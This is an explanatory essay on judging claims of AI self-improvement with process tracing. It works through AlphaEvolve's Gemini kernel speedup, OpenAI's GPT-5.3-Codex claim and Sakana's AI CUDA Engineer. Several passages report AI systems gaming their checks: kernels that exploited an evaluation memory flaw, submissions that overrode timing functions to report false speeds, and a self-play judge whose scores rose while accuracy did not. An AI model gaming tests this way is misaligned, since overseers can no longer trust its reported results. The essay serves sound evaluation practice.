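# What a single well-traced case can show about AI self-improvement

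## Process tracing and the claim that an AI improved itself

Process tracing is a method for working out what caused an outcome in a single case. Political scientists developed most of it to explain wars, elections and other events that nobody can rerun. The investigator examines the steps between the supposed cause and the outcome, and asks which explanation fits them best. Detectives and doctors reason in much the same way.

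AI research now produces cases that suit process tracing. An AI system proposes a change to itself or to the code that trains its successor, a test shows a gain, the change is kept, and the resulting system does better. What would one such case prove if every step were on record, from the prompt that set the AI to work, through its proposal and the versions it discarded, to the final scores?

A single well-traced case could prove that a particular proposal produced a particular gain. It would not by itself show that the same procedure would work again, or that the system became better at improving itself. People use "the AI improved itself" to mean any of these three things, which is a large part of why such cases are hard to judge.

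### Evidence from inside one case

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) defines the method as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence that an investigator selects and analyses in light of stated questions and hypotheses. Quantitative researchers mostly work with what he calls data-set observations, which are rows in a table with the same columns for every case. Process tracers work with causal-process observations, which are single pieces of information about how events unfolded in one case and may have no counterpart in any other.

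An imaginary coding agent solves 40% of a set of programming tasks. Its harness (the code around a model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search) shows the model only the first 50 lines of output when a test fails. The agent reads the logs of its failures and proposes showing the last 200 lines instead. With that edit, it solves 46%.

In a table of a hundred agents this case is one row: edited its own harness, yes; gain, six points. Inside the case there is far more to check. Did the useful error messages really sit beyond line 50? Had the agent read one of those cut-off logs before it made the proposal? Once the longer output was visible, did the model open the files that the error messages named? And are the newly solved tasks the ones with long output? If the gain turned out to be just as large on tasks whose output had always fitted into 50 lines, the edit would be a poor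 explanation of it, however clean the before-and-after scores. (Collier sorts checks of this kind into four tests, by whether passing one is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation.)

Collier warns that the analysis fails if the investigator has not first adequately described what was there at each step. For software, this includes identifying the version in use. If nobody can say which version of the harness produced the 46%, the questions above cannot be answered.

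A mechanism connects the steps. It is a set of parts and activities arranged so that they regularly bring about a certain change. In the example, the cut-off hid the error message, the edit exposed it, and the model could then repair the error. Two things can regularly occur together without such a mechanism connecting them. A barometer reliably falls before a storm but does not cause it, because falling air pressure causes both. Similarly, if agents edit their harnesses more and more often over a year while their scores climb, a stronger underlying model may be causing both trends.

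Such an inquiry has no natural stopping point. One could ask why the model could interpret the error message, and then which of its weights were responsible. Process tracers stop when further detail is unlikely to change which explanation they believe. Similarly, doctors in the 1960s had good reason to tell people not to smoke, well before anyone knew in detail how smoking leads to cancer.

### Single and general causal claims

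"This edit raised this agent's score" is a causal claim about one case, while "Agents that edit their own harnesses get better scores" is a general claim. Evidence for either can be weak evidence for the other.

Courts regularly run into this difference. Freedman (2009), in *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, a collection of the statistician's papers, discusses the swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Epidemiologists designed their methods to show that an exposure raises the risk of a disease across a population, but a court wants to know whether the exposure caused this plaintiff's disease. Because individuals differ, the population figure leaves considerable uncertainty about the plaintiff's case.

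A little notation shows where the gap comes from. Write the outcome in case *i* as

O(i) = α(i)·T(i) + W(i)

where T(i) is 1 if the case received the treatment and 0 if it did not, α(i) is the amount that the treatment adds in that case, and W(i) is everything else that affects the outcome. The value of α varies because a treatment needs the right circumstances: longer test output adds nothing for a model that cannot make sense of error messages. A randomised experiment with perfectly balanced groups gives the average of α(i) over the cases in it. If that average is above zero, the treatment must have helped in some of them. The experiment does not reveal which ones, and the treatment may have done harm in others.

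A single causal claim concerns α(i), the edit's effect on one particular agent *i*, and process tracing tries to determine that value, or at least its sign. Its limitation is the reverse of an experiment's, which can estimate the average effect but not the effect on a particular agent. Even proof that the edit helped one agent doesn't establish the average effect or show that the edit would help the next agent.

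Neither method solves the basic problem that nobody can observe the same case both with and without the treatment. For a war or an election, evidence about the steps between cause and outcome is often the best substitute. With software, an investigator can sometimes get closer to that comparison by restoring a saved copy and running it again without the edit.

### The dispute over small samples

Political scientists argued for years about whether one case can support a causal conclusion. In *Designing Social Inquiry*, King, Keohane and Verba (1994) urged qualitative researchers to follow the same logic of inference as quantitative ones, and ended with a chapter on increasing the number of observations. The worry behind this advice is sound, because a single observation can't separate the effects of several possible causes. If a coding agent improves after getting a new harness, a new model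 and new prompts, a single score can't show how much each change contributed.

According to *Process Analytics in Political Science*, the book reduced qualitative work to variables and the search for causal effects, and the reaction against it helped turn the mainstream towards studying process. In *Rethinking Social Inquiry*, Henry Brady, David Collier and others argued that observations about process provide a kind of evidence that rows in a table do not, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how much evidence a researcher has. The psychologist Donald Campbell had laid the groundwork in a 1975 article on "degrees of freedom" and the case study. A theory about one case has many implications, and each one the investigator checks could show that the theory is wrong. Collier considers Campbell's "pattern matching" closely related to process tracing.

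*Causal Process “Observation”* disputes this, arguing that nobody can meaningfully add qualitative information of this sort to a quantitative data set, and that what Brady, Collier and their co-author Jason Seawright recommended amounted to good standard research design. The objection has some force against a researcher who wants to add a log excerpt to a regression as another row. It matters much less to someone judging a single case, who has no data set to add to.

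The more serious limit is that the checks may not be independent. Many checks on one case provide more evidence than a single check only if their results could have differed. In the example, the position of the error messages and the list of newly solved tasks come from different sources, and either could have contradicted the explanation while the other supported it. But the same model wrote both the agent's stated reason for the edit and the change log summary, probably from the same context, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

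### John Snow and the water supply

The London physician John Snow used both kinds of evidence in his work on cholera in the 1850s. He held that people caught the disease by swallowing something, often in their drinking water, when many doctors blamed bad air. Freedman (1999), in *From association to causation*, credits him with demonstrating this through natural experiments and "convergent lines of evidence".

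Part of Snow's evidence came from reports of people who fell ill soon after contact with a sufferer. He argued in 1855 that not even a tenth of these illnesses could have followed one another by coincidence. He was probably right, but the more important rival explanation was bad air, and neighbours who breathed the same bad air would also fall ill one after another. Snow also observed that people could sit in the same room as a patient, and nurse him, without necessarily catching the disease. This was stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain if the poison travels through the air but unsurprising if a person has to swallow it.

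The most famous episode supplies some of the weakest evidence. In 1854 Snow linked a burst of deaths in Soho to the water pump in Broad Street, the authorities disabled the pump, and the outbreak ended. But Inferential Thinking's *Observation and Visualization* points out that the epidemic was already declining by then, so the timing doesn't show how much disabling the pump contributed. A parish committee later came closer to finding a missing link when it identified the probable first case, a five-month-old infant whose family's cesspool leaked close to the well.

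Snow's strongest evidence came from comparing the customers of two companies that piped water to the same districts of south London, often to houses in the same street. One company had moved its intake up the Thames, clear of the city's sewage, and the other had not. The death rate among the second company's customers was more than eight times as high. The editors of Freedman's collection consider this the epitome of a natural experiment because Snow showed, through extensive legwork, that households were divided between the companies almost as if at random.

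Snow's argument therefore relied on both single cases and numbers. The individual histories suggested how the disease travelled, the household comparison showed that the water made a large difference, and each made the other easier to believe. Freedman (2009), in *On Types of Scientific Inquiry*, recommends combining evidence in this way, with "a healthy dose of skepticism". Many of Snow's contemporaries were sceptical and thought his work ingenious but seriously flawed.

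A case of claimed AI self-improvement usually includes one score from before the edit and one from after. If the team also switched to a newer model that week, anyone who relies on those two scores alone will credit the edit with gains that came from the newer model.

### What an AI system can improve

The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the cause. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, 74% of them from 2026, and complain that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) conflates very different ambitions. They define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". The improvement can be to any of the following.

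- **An answer.** In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. The gain disappears when the task ends.
- **The harness.** An agent edits its prompts, tools, memory or code, as in the imaginary example, and the edit stays in place for later tasks.
- **The model's weights.** The system generates data or rewards for its own training. With STaR, for instance, a model trains on those of its own worked solutions that reached the right answer.
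- **Training code and other research machinery.** AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, discovers algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. Here the beneficiary is often a successor and not the system that did the work.
- **The improver.** This is the part of a system that proposes changes, as distinct from the part that undergoes them.

A system can also alter its own evaluator, and then a rising score may reflect nothing more than easier marking.

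These changes differ a good deal in how easily an investigator can trace them. Anyone can read a harness edit line by line and follow its effects through the logs. A change to the weights is a shift in a very large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so the investigator has to infer that step in the causal chain from what went into the training and how the model behaved afterwards.

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which the gains make the system better at producing further gains. The idea is much older than the systems. Chen, Wang and Qu trace it to I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove that the rewrite helps. They draw the line slightly differently, separating "bounded" refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from an open-ended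 kind in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and no fixed outside standard remains. A loop that rewrites its improver but is scored by an unchanging external test doesn't fit neatly into either category. It may well be recursive by the first definition, and claims about it are easier to check because the test stays the same.

### Five claims that need different evidence

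*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) surveys how 114 studies evaluated their improvement loops and distinguishes five claims that such studies make. The examples below continue with the imaginary coding agent. A held-out test is an evaluation on tasks that were not used to choose which changes to keep.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better product | After ten rounds of edits the agent solves 58% of held-out tasks, against 40% at the start. | A held-out test of the first and last versions, with equal evaluation budgets and a grader independent of the loop's own judge |
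| Accumulation | The versions from rounds 3, 6 and 10 solve 47%, 53% and 58% of the same held-out tasks. | Scores for each retained round on one fixed held-out test |
| Repeatability | Four fresh runs from the same starting agent end between 54% and 60%. | At least two independent reruns of the whole loop, with the variation between them |
| Better improver | Working on the same original agent with the same budget, the round-10 improver reaches 63% and the original improver 58%. | A swap test: earlier and later improvers, same starting system, same budget |
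| Compounding | In swap tests after rounds 10, 20 and 30, the gain from the newest improver grows from 5 points to 8 and then to 13. | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

A loop's own evidence may not support even the most modest claim of self-improvement, because the development score, which determines what the loop keeps, can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden exact-match test stayed the same. They also cite a robotics study in which successive changes passed their tests but the robot never completed the target task.

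One run may also produce a better product by luck, if a good edit happens to turn up early. Only further runs can show whether the loop tends to find such edits. Evidence that improvements accumulated within one run can't show this. Repeatability doesn't imply accumulation either, because a loop might reach roughly the same end point every time by making one useful change and nine useless ones.

None of these three claims requires recursion. An improver that never changes can produce better products, add to its gains each round and do so reliably, and many useful systems work like that. Only the claim that the improver itself got better is distinctively recursive, and the ability to edit an improver is no evidence that the edits helped. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a small example of how a run can mislead. Suppose a system can be in state A or state B, with the same score in both, and that any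 improver adds 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the early improver happened to work on A and the later one on B, the later one looks better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good.

The opposite error is also possible. A system's gains shrink as it nears the top of its test, so an improver that is getting better may look as if it were getting worse. The five claims therefore cannot be ranked so that each one includes all those below it. For example, a later improver can beat an earlier one from the same starting point even though the original run never accumulated any gains.

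A complete record with held-out scores for the first, last and intermediate versions can support the claims about the product and about accumulation, and evidence about the steps can tie particular gains to particular edits. But the record covers only one run, so it contains no repetition. If the improver changes only along with the rest of the system, the record also shows each improver working only on the version that existed at the time. Comparing improvers requires running the later one on an earlier system it never worked on, which more logging of the same run can't replace.

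A test of MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improver, started with two copies of one released system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with equal budgets. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is good evidence that the updated improver was better from that starting point, but it is one comparison. Showing that improvement compounds would require a series of comparisons in which the 2.3-point margin grew.

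## Stating the claim and drawing the causal chain

In February 2026 OpenAI made a claim that fits none of these five neatly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the new coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". To test that, one needs to know what the model's help changed and what would have happened without it, and the phrase gives neither. The announcement is more specific about the work:

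- Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns over its course and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that let them compare the model's behaviour with that of earlier models.
- Engineers used it to adapt the harness, and to find bugs in how the harness presented context to the model.
- During early user testing, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text classifiers to estimate how often users seemed satisfied, ran them over the session logs and reported the results.
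- At launch, the model adjusted the number of GPUs in service as traffic rose and fell.

The order of events rules some of this out. Managing GPUs at launch cannot have helped create the model, which already existed, and the analysis of user tests can have helped only if OpenAI then changed the model or its harness. Debugging the training run is the most likely to have helped. But "Codex" is a product that had also run on earlier models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, so the name doesn't show which model did the debugging. OpenAI does say that early versions of the new model helped debug its training, but it doesn't say how much of the work they did and how much an older model did.

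Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines such as "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because some other software firms were using AI for similar jobs. That objection to the headlines is fair, but the help may still have made a difference, since routine debugging can rescue a training run.

At least four claims could lie behind the phrase.

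| Possible meaning | What to compare with | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI could not have made the model without AI help | The same project with no AI model | A fault that stopped the work and that staff had failed to fix |
| AI help finished the model sooner | The same project with no AI model, or with more engineers | Dated records of delays that the AI prevented |
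| AI help made the finished model better | The same project without the AI's fixes | A particular fix, and a gain in score that disappears without it |
| The new model's early versions helped in ways an older model could not | The same project with GPT-5.2-Codex doing the work | Both models' attempts at the same faults |

OpenAI's own summary, that the new capabilities brought "powerful acceleration" to its teams, comes closest to the claim about speed.

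### Choosing the counterfactual

A counterfactual is what would have happened if the supposed cause had been absent. For an AI model, "absent" can mean that the team had no model at all, that it had last year's model, or that it spent the money on more engineers. A model can easily make a difference compared with having no model but not compared with having last year's.

The right comparison depends on what the claim is for. Someone who wants to know how far OpenAI depends on AI should compare with no model, and someone deciding on a budget should compare with more engineers. Someone asking whether improvement is self-reinforcing should compare with the older model, because that requires each model to help more than the one before.

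OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released the same day, compares the new model with the older one, GPT-5.2-Codex. One test uses 20 real research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model receives the code and data from the affected runs and has to find the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex on this test, and the two scored similarly on reproducing code changes from a large internal repository. But in the announcement's benchmarks, the new model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures command-line work, while the older one scored 64.0%. So the older model might have diagnosed the training problems about as well, though it would probably have been worse at carrying out the fixes.

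OpenAI also ruled out "High" capability at AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. This is consistent with the claim that the model was "instrumental in creating itself". The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, notes that the threshold is very high, and an assistant well below it could still find an important bug.

The announcement doesn't link any of the listed tasks to a measured change in the finished model. An investigator can therefore state the claim properly but needs a case with numbers to trace it much further.

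### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini kernel

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a case with numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models the system itself runs on.

The part is a kernel, a specialised program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, in this case matrix multiplication. It has to cut large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else the kernel is doing. Google's engineers had written a rule, or heuristic, for choosing the size, and the team used AlphaEvolve to look for a better one.

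A person gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and supplies code that scores each version. AlphaEvolve then puts earlier versions that scored well into a prompt, along with their scores, and asks a Gemini model for an edit. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. For the kernel, the score was the running time on Google's chips. The team collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users worked with, gave half of them to the search, and kept the other half for testing.

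The new heuristic, which Google put into production, made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' heuristic did. Novikov and colleagues report "a corresponding 1% reduction" in Gemini's training time.

A causal chain lists in order the steps, or links, from a proposed cause to an outcome. For the case to count as recursive self-improvement, the chain needs six links.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
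| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People set the problem and the scorer, and Gemini proposed code | A description of the set-up, without the prompts or proposals from this run | Documented in outline |
| 2. The scorer picked one version | A description of the selection method, without the rejected versions | Documented in outline |
| 3. That version made the kernel about 23% faster | Timings on real chips, against the engineers' heuristic | Documented |
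| 4. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by about 1% | A stated figure, with no account of how the team obtained it | Reported |
| 5. A later Gemini was different because of the saving | Use in production, but no named model and no stated effect on it | Partly assumed |
| 6. That Gemini made AlphaEvolve a better improver | Tests of AlphaEvolve with stronger and weaker models | Assumed |

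People did more in the first link than start AlphaEvolve running. Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team tries to identify critical pieces to accelerate (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that in mathematics, experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. When Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale, users still had to supply the starting program and the scorer (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Chen and colleagues call an arrangement "human-on-the-loop" when an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. The kernel case appears to be one of these.

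The 1% in the fourth link could be a measurement or a calculation from the 23%. The team also used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and reports that measurements after deployment confirmed a simulator's predictions. It reports no such check for Gemini's training.

Google would have trained a later Gemini anyway, so the fifth link requires showing that the saving made that model cheaper, earlier or larger. The change was probably too small to see in the model's abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and cites a newer estimate of sixfold. At those rates the whole field gains 1% every two or three days. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time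 and so strictly belongs to a different trend. The same report attributes most of the progress to many small changes that add up, so a 1% saving is a respectable contribution, but its effects are very hard to trace any further.

There is some indirect evidence for the last link. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked better as the model inside it improved. In one experiment they replaced its mixture of models with a single small one, and it became worse at finding fast ways to multiply matrices. So a better Gemini probably makes a better improver, at least when the difference between models is large. The experiment did not test a Gemini that differs from its predecessor only by the improvement a 1% saving makes possible. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, which could improve them more directly, but they had not yet done this.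 They describe the gains so far as "moderate" and say that feedback takes months to reach the next AlphaEvolve.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported many more results. The system had become a regular tool in designing Google's next AI chips. In two days it had found better rules for what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken months of intensive human effort, and it had cut the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20%. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its large models. These results make it more believable that the first three links hold generally. But the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time and doesn't report that a later Gemini made AlphaEvolve better at improving anything.

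### Checking the sizes against each other

An investigator can test the third and fourth links without any access to Google's logs, because the two figures have to be compatible. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, which is a saving of about 19%. If the kernel took up a share *s* of training time, and nothing else changed, then

total saving = 0.19 × *s*

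A total saving of 1% therefore implies that the share *s* was about 5%. If "23% speedup" instead means that the running time fell by 23%, *s* is just over 4%. Rounding matters more, because a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts *s* between roughly 3% and 8%.

A 5% share is reasonable for one kernel among many, though it would be far too low for matrix multiplication as a whole, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a language model. The paper doesn't publish the kernel's share, but someone at Google could look it up. If the share were 30%, the saving should have been more than 5%, and the reported 1% would need explaining.

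Even if the kernel took no time, training time would fall by only about 5%. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%, less than the first, because the kernel would already be a smaller part of the total. Gains that keep growing would have to come from finding new parts to improve.

### Why long chains need strong links

Suppose that each of the six links has a 95% chance of being right, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all six are right is

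0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

A chain in which every link looks nearly certain therefore has about a one-in-four chance of containing an error. To be 90% confident in the whole chain, we would need to be about 98% confident in each link.

The weakest link matters most. If the first five links each have a 95% chance of holding and the sixth has only a 20% chance, the whole chain has about a 15% chance. Perfect evidence for the first five would raise that only to 20%. More detail about the kernel's timings would therefore do little to show whether AlphaEvolve is recursively improving itself.

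This calculation is easy to abuse. A sceptic can make almost any claim look improbable by cutting it into twenty steps and giving each one 95%. But dividing the third link into "the code compiled", "the code ran" and "the code ran faster" adds no new doubt, so the three parts together should have the same probability as the original link. The links also aren't really independent. The first four rest mainly on one paper by the people who built the system. If the paper is reliable, all four probably hold, but if not, several could fail together. Simply multiplying the probabilities therefore underestimates the chance that every link holds.

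The product is also only the probability that events followed this particular path. A later Gemini may well have improved AlphaEvolve for reasons unrelated to the kernel, such as better training data, and the chain would then be wrong even though the improvement was real.

### Three rival explanations

A rival explanation is a different account of the same outcome. "Perhaps people did it" is too vague to count as one, because almost any evidence would fit it. A useful rival predicts something that the original account doesn't, or at least makes it much more likely than the original does.

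A rival explanation is that an engineer had already worked out the important part of the heuristic, and AlphaEvolve refined it. The idea would have entered through the starting program or the prompt, where users can put instructions, code and research papers. In that case, the pattern behind the gain should be visible there before Gemini proposes its first edit, and a run from a bare starting program should lose most of the gain. If the idea came from Gemini, the pattern should first appear in one of its edits.

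People can help in this way. When Novikov and colleagues searched for new matrix-multiplication algorithms, adding their own ideas to the starting program improved some of the results. The same difficulty arises outside Google. *Waypoint* (2026) used an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to develop a heuristic for choosing tile sizes on ordinary processors. After 100 rounds, the heuristic's choices were, by the paper's own estimate, at most 1.94% slower than the best that the project's tool had found. But the starting programs drew on patterns in that tool's output, so we can't tell from the result how much the search added.

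The rival explanation may also be partly right. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes an agent that writes kernels at Meta, acknowledges that human experts might have thought of one of its central ideas, combining two operations into one. It credits the agent with the trial and error needed to find the right tile sizes, and a tiling heuristic consists largely of such details.

**The gain was a measurement error.** Timings vary from run to run, so a search that tries thousands of versions may keep one that only had a lucky timing. A kernel can also run faster in isolation without speeding up a full training run, for instance because the chips were already waiting for data. If this explanation is right, the 23% should shrink on repeated timings and on shapes the search never used, and the time per training step should barely change after the new heuristic goes in.

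The team's precautions count against the rival explanation. They timed the kernels on real chips, kept half the shapes out of the search, and let the heuristic change only how the kernel divided the work, not the mathematics. But the paper gives the 23% as an average "across all kernels", with no separate figure for the held-out shapes. Publishing that figure would take little effort and would weaken the rival explanation considerably. Comparing the logs from just before and after the change would test the 1% figure.

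**The gain would have come anyway.** Under this rival explanation, AlphaEvolve found the heuristic and the heuristic works, but AlphaEvolve's involvement made little difference because engineers or another tool would soon have found something as good. If that is right, there should be plans for the same work from before the run, and similar gains elsewhere at about the same time.

Google might have found the kernel speedup without AlphaEvolve, as happened with another of the system's improvements. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, but Novikov and colleagues report that other design tools independently caught the same improvement later in the process. KernelEvolve reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on Meta's production workloads within months of AlphaEvolve's announcement. Those are different kernels on different systems, so they show only that other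 companies could achieve similar automated gains. However, Google's experts had already written a heuristic for this kernel and had missed the 23% speedup that AlphaEvolve found.

If the alternative was to assign more engineers, AlphaEvolve's credit depends on how much later they would have found the same heuristic. The paper says that AlphaEvolve replaced "several months" of engineering with days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the blog post announcing the system, says "weeks". Assuming that Gemini is always in training, if the engineers would have taken three weeks longer, AlphaEvolve saved 1% of three weeks' training, or about five hours. If they would have taken six months longer, it saved nearly two days. The discrepancy between the two company documents therefore changes the estimate about ninefold.

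### Where to start and stop

Any chain could run further back, to the training of Gemini 2.0 or the design of the chips. Those events were necessary, but the original explanation and all three rivals include them, so evidence about them wouldn't favour any of the four. The chain should start just early enough to include the events each rival relies on. Here, that is when people wrote the problem, the starting program and the scorer, because a human idea would have entered then. A chain that began with Gemini's first proposal would rule out the human-idea explanation without testing it.

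The chain should stop at the outcome stated in the claim. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve accelerated the training of the model underlying it, which requires only the first four links. Even that wording is a little loose, because Gemini 2.0 proposed the code after its own training was over, so the saving went to other Gemini models. Anyone who cites the case as recursive self-improvement also has to show the fifth and sixth links, and the sixth requires a swap test that compares AlphaEvolve's performance with the earlier and the later Gemini.

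## Weighing the evidence for each link

Someone at Google could probably settle several of the open questions about AlphaEvolve in an afternoon by looking through the files the search saved as it ran. How much a piece of evidence should change our minds depends on where it came from and whether we would expect to see it even if a rival explanation were true.

### What a usable record contains

A record consists of the prompts, logs, code changes, scores and rejected attempts that a team saves while the process runs. To trace a claim of self-improvement, it should contain at least:

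- the starting program, and the exact version of each model that worked on it
- every prompt in full, including any instructions, code or documents that people added
- every proposal in order, including those that the loop rejected
- the score of each proposal, with the version of the code that calculated it
- anything that people changed, stopped or restarted during the run

Rejected proposals help to show where an idea came from. If the winning rule for tile sizes came after a dozen failures, each a little closer than the last, the search probably found it. If the rule was already complete in the first proposal, someone may have put it in the prompt, or the model may have seen it in its training data. The version of the scoring code also matters, because changing that code can raise a score even when the system stays the same.

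For most links, an investigator should trust automatic logs and code history first, then measurements by people with no stake in the result, then interviews, and announcements last. Software writes the logs at the time, before anyone knows which proposal will matter. Outside measurements are harder to slant, but they usually begin after the event and show only what the finished system does. Interviews can cover things that no log records, such as a suggestion over lunch, but people's memories shift once they know how things turned out. Whoever writes an announcement chooses what goes in it and usually wants the result to look good.

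This order depends on the question. An outside timing is better evidence that a kernel is fast than the developer's own log, but it can't show who thought of the kernel. Automatic logs can also be wrong if the system under test can reach the code that writes them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, found 134 submissions that overrode the timing functions to report falsely short running times. Before relying on a log, an investigator should therefore check whether the improver had permission to alter it.

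### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for evidence of this kind in 1997, and Andrew Bennett, David Collier and others developed them further. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. Suppose the claim is that an AI system thought of the change that made a kernel faster.

A **straw in the wind** is evidence that makes a claim slightly more or less likely. If the engineers credit the AI with the idea, the claim that it came from the AI becomes somewhat more likely, but the engineers could be sincere and still be wrong.

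An explanation has to pass a **hoop test** to remain possible, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, if an idea for a change came from the AI, the AI must have proposed it before anyone else added it to the code. The claim fails if the code history shows that an engineer made the same change a week before the run. Finding no earlier change leaves the claim possible but unproven, because an engineer could have suggested the idea without writing any code.

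Passing a **smoking gun** test strongly supports the explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. For example, the log might show the model reaching the idea through a series of failed attempts, with no hint of it in any prompt. That would be very surprising if a person had supplied the idea. But the lack of such attempts is only weak evidence against the model being the source, because it could have found the idea in one step.

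A **doubly decisive** test supports one explanation and eliminates the others. Such tests are rare in political science, but re-running saved software with one edit removed comes closer to being one.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Nearly every kernel that reaches the timing stage compiles, so compiling is almost no evidence that a gain is real. Far fewer false gains would survive a test on matrix sizes that the search never used, so a kernel that passes it deserves more confidence. Smoking-gun tests vary in difficulty too. If the harness saves the model's reasoning for every proposal, we would expect an idea that came from the AI to appear there, so its absence is evidence against the AI being the source.

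Mahoney also shows how to establish a long causal connection from two shorter ones. If the AI's proposal was necessary for a piece of code, and the code was necessary for the gain, then the proposal was necessary for the gain. Each step is usually easier to check than the whole connection, since the events are closer together. But the code wasn't necessary for the gain if an engineer would soon have written something just as good.

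### Checking that the gain exists

A basic requirement for Mahoney is that both the cause and the outcome actually occurred. For AI self-improvement, the first hoop test is therefore whether the gain exists. Most of the large gains that the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced in February 2025 failed this test.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. They then proposed batches of faster versions. The evaluation code compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its speed, and the system added good kernels to the prompts for later proposals. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) predicted that work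 of this kind would compound as smarter systems design better kernels for training their successors.

The team used KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues also claimed speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, in which every entry above the diagonal is zero.

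A reader could have doubted the 147-fold speedup without running any code. A kernel that skips all the zeros needs about a sixth of the arithmetic of an ordinary matrix multiplication. The remaining factor of nearly 25 would have to come from PyTorch using the chip very inefficiently, which is unlikely for large matrices because engineers have spent decades tuning matrix multiplication.

Outside users tried to verify the speedups and could not. Within four days of the report, Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels pass without a real check of their answers. The company had also found other exploits. It said it had made the evaluation more robust, promised to revise the paper, and apologised. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) originally reported the claims and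 now quotes Sakana's statement at the top. The original text says Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, so the team knew about this sort of cheating and had stopped one form of it.

*KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, describes a flaw that was probably similar. PyTorch's correct answer is still in the GPU's memory when the new kernel runs. If the evaluation code then reads the kernel's output from the same place, it gets PyTorch's answer, so a kernel that does nothing passes as correct and also runs very fast.

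The update suggests a hoop test that needs only arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the usual 16-bit precision, so no kernel can finish in less than

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

If a kernel appears to run faster than the hardware allows, it has skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) automatically flags any kernel that beats the hardware limit by more than 10%, a margin that allows for measurement noise. This test catches only extreme cases. If PyTorch takes ten times the minimum possible time, a false fivefold speedup will pass because the kernel still appears to take twice the minimum.

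*EvoEngineer* (2025) checked how much of Sakana's gain was real by re-testing the released kernels on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks and rebuilding the system with the exploit closed.

| Simplest KernelBench tasks | Median speed relative to PyTorch | Tasks with a speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
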